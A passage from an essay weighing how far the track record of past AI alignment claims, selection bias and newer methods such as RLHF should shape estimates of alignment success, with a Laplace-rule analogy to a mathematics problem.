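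Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely give a better impression. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. A reader commenting on Garfinkel's LessWrong link-post asked why he had not chosen a balanced set. Garfinkel later accepted that he should have explained how he picked the examples.

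On the original forum, another critic argued that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with a clean record have one because they never made a big claim. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probability estimates deserving unusual weight. A third participant explained why the exact probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one out of 10,000 possible futures, compared with more than half of them if the risk is below 50 percent.

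Garfinkel's distinction seems right, and it applies to the optimists too. Leike and Amodei may have excellent ideas about alignment and still be poor judges of how soon those ideas will work. But Garfinkel's critics were right about his selection of examples, because a list of chosen mistakes can show that a person is capable of serious overconfidence without showing how often they are overconfident.

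The 18 claims above are also a selection, and adding hypothetical missing cases shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose 20 small projects made modest claims and failed, and nobody wrote about them. The record for modest claims would then be five successes in 27, and the estimate would fall from 67 percent to 21 percent. Such projects quite likely exist, so the 67 percent figure is not very secure.

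Three missing successes would raise the estimate for broad claims from 20 percent to 50, but it is unlikely that someone gave AI dependable values across many tasks without anyone noticing. Missing failures are more plausible, and they would lower the estimate. Selection bias therefore weakens the favorable findings more than the unfavorable ones.

### The objection that today's methods are different

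Defenders of current work can also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have widely used models, while the Singularity Institute had a document. Developers can watch these models fail, retrain them and measure the change. The programming language that the institute abandoned in 2003 is therefore probably weak evidence about RLHF.

A new method is a good reason not to treat all the cases as equals, but it isn't enough on its own, because each group in this history could have pointed to one. The Andersons had a program that learned from cases, Winfield had a simulator, and Delphi's developers had a neural network. A new method should change the odds to the extent that it removes whatever stopped the earlier ones.

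Language models have removed one large obstacle, the need for a person to turn every situation into scores, because they can read an ordinary description and pick out much of what matters. It is still hard to know how a system will act in untested situations. In one respect language models have made this harder, since anyone could read the Andersons' rule and work out what the robot would do, but nobody can do that with a large network.

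### The objection that a problem is solved only once

Until a problem is solved, every attempt to solve it has failed. Armstrong and Sotala noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved, because insight is so hard to foresee. The Navier–Stokes problem became a Millennium Prize problem in 2000, and by the start of 2026 it had gone 25 full years without a solution. Laplace's rule therefore gave a 1 ÷ 27 chance, or about 3.7 percent, that it would be solved in 2026, and it was solved that September.

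Anyone who used the estimate for every old problem in an ordinary year would have done well, but it left out what was special about 2026, when AI was solving one famous problem after another. Someone who relies only on the record of past alignment claims could miss a similar change.

But mathematicians did not have to rely on anyone's record to accept the proof. Suppose a proof checker always accepts a correct proof and accepts a false one only once in a million times. Someone who initially gave the proof a 3.7 percent chance of being correct should be more than 99.9 percent sure of it after the checker accepts it. If they gave an alignment claim the same initial chance, a pass on the stronger of the two tests in the table would raise it to only about 63 percent.
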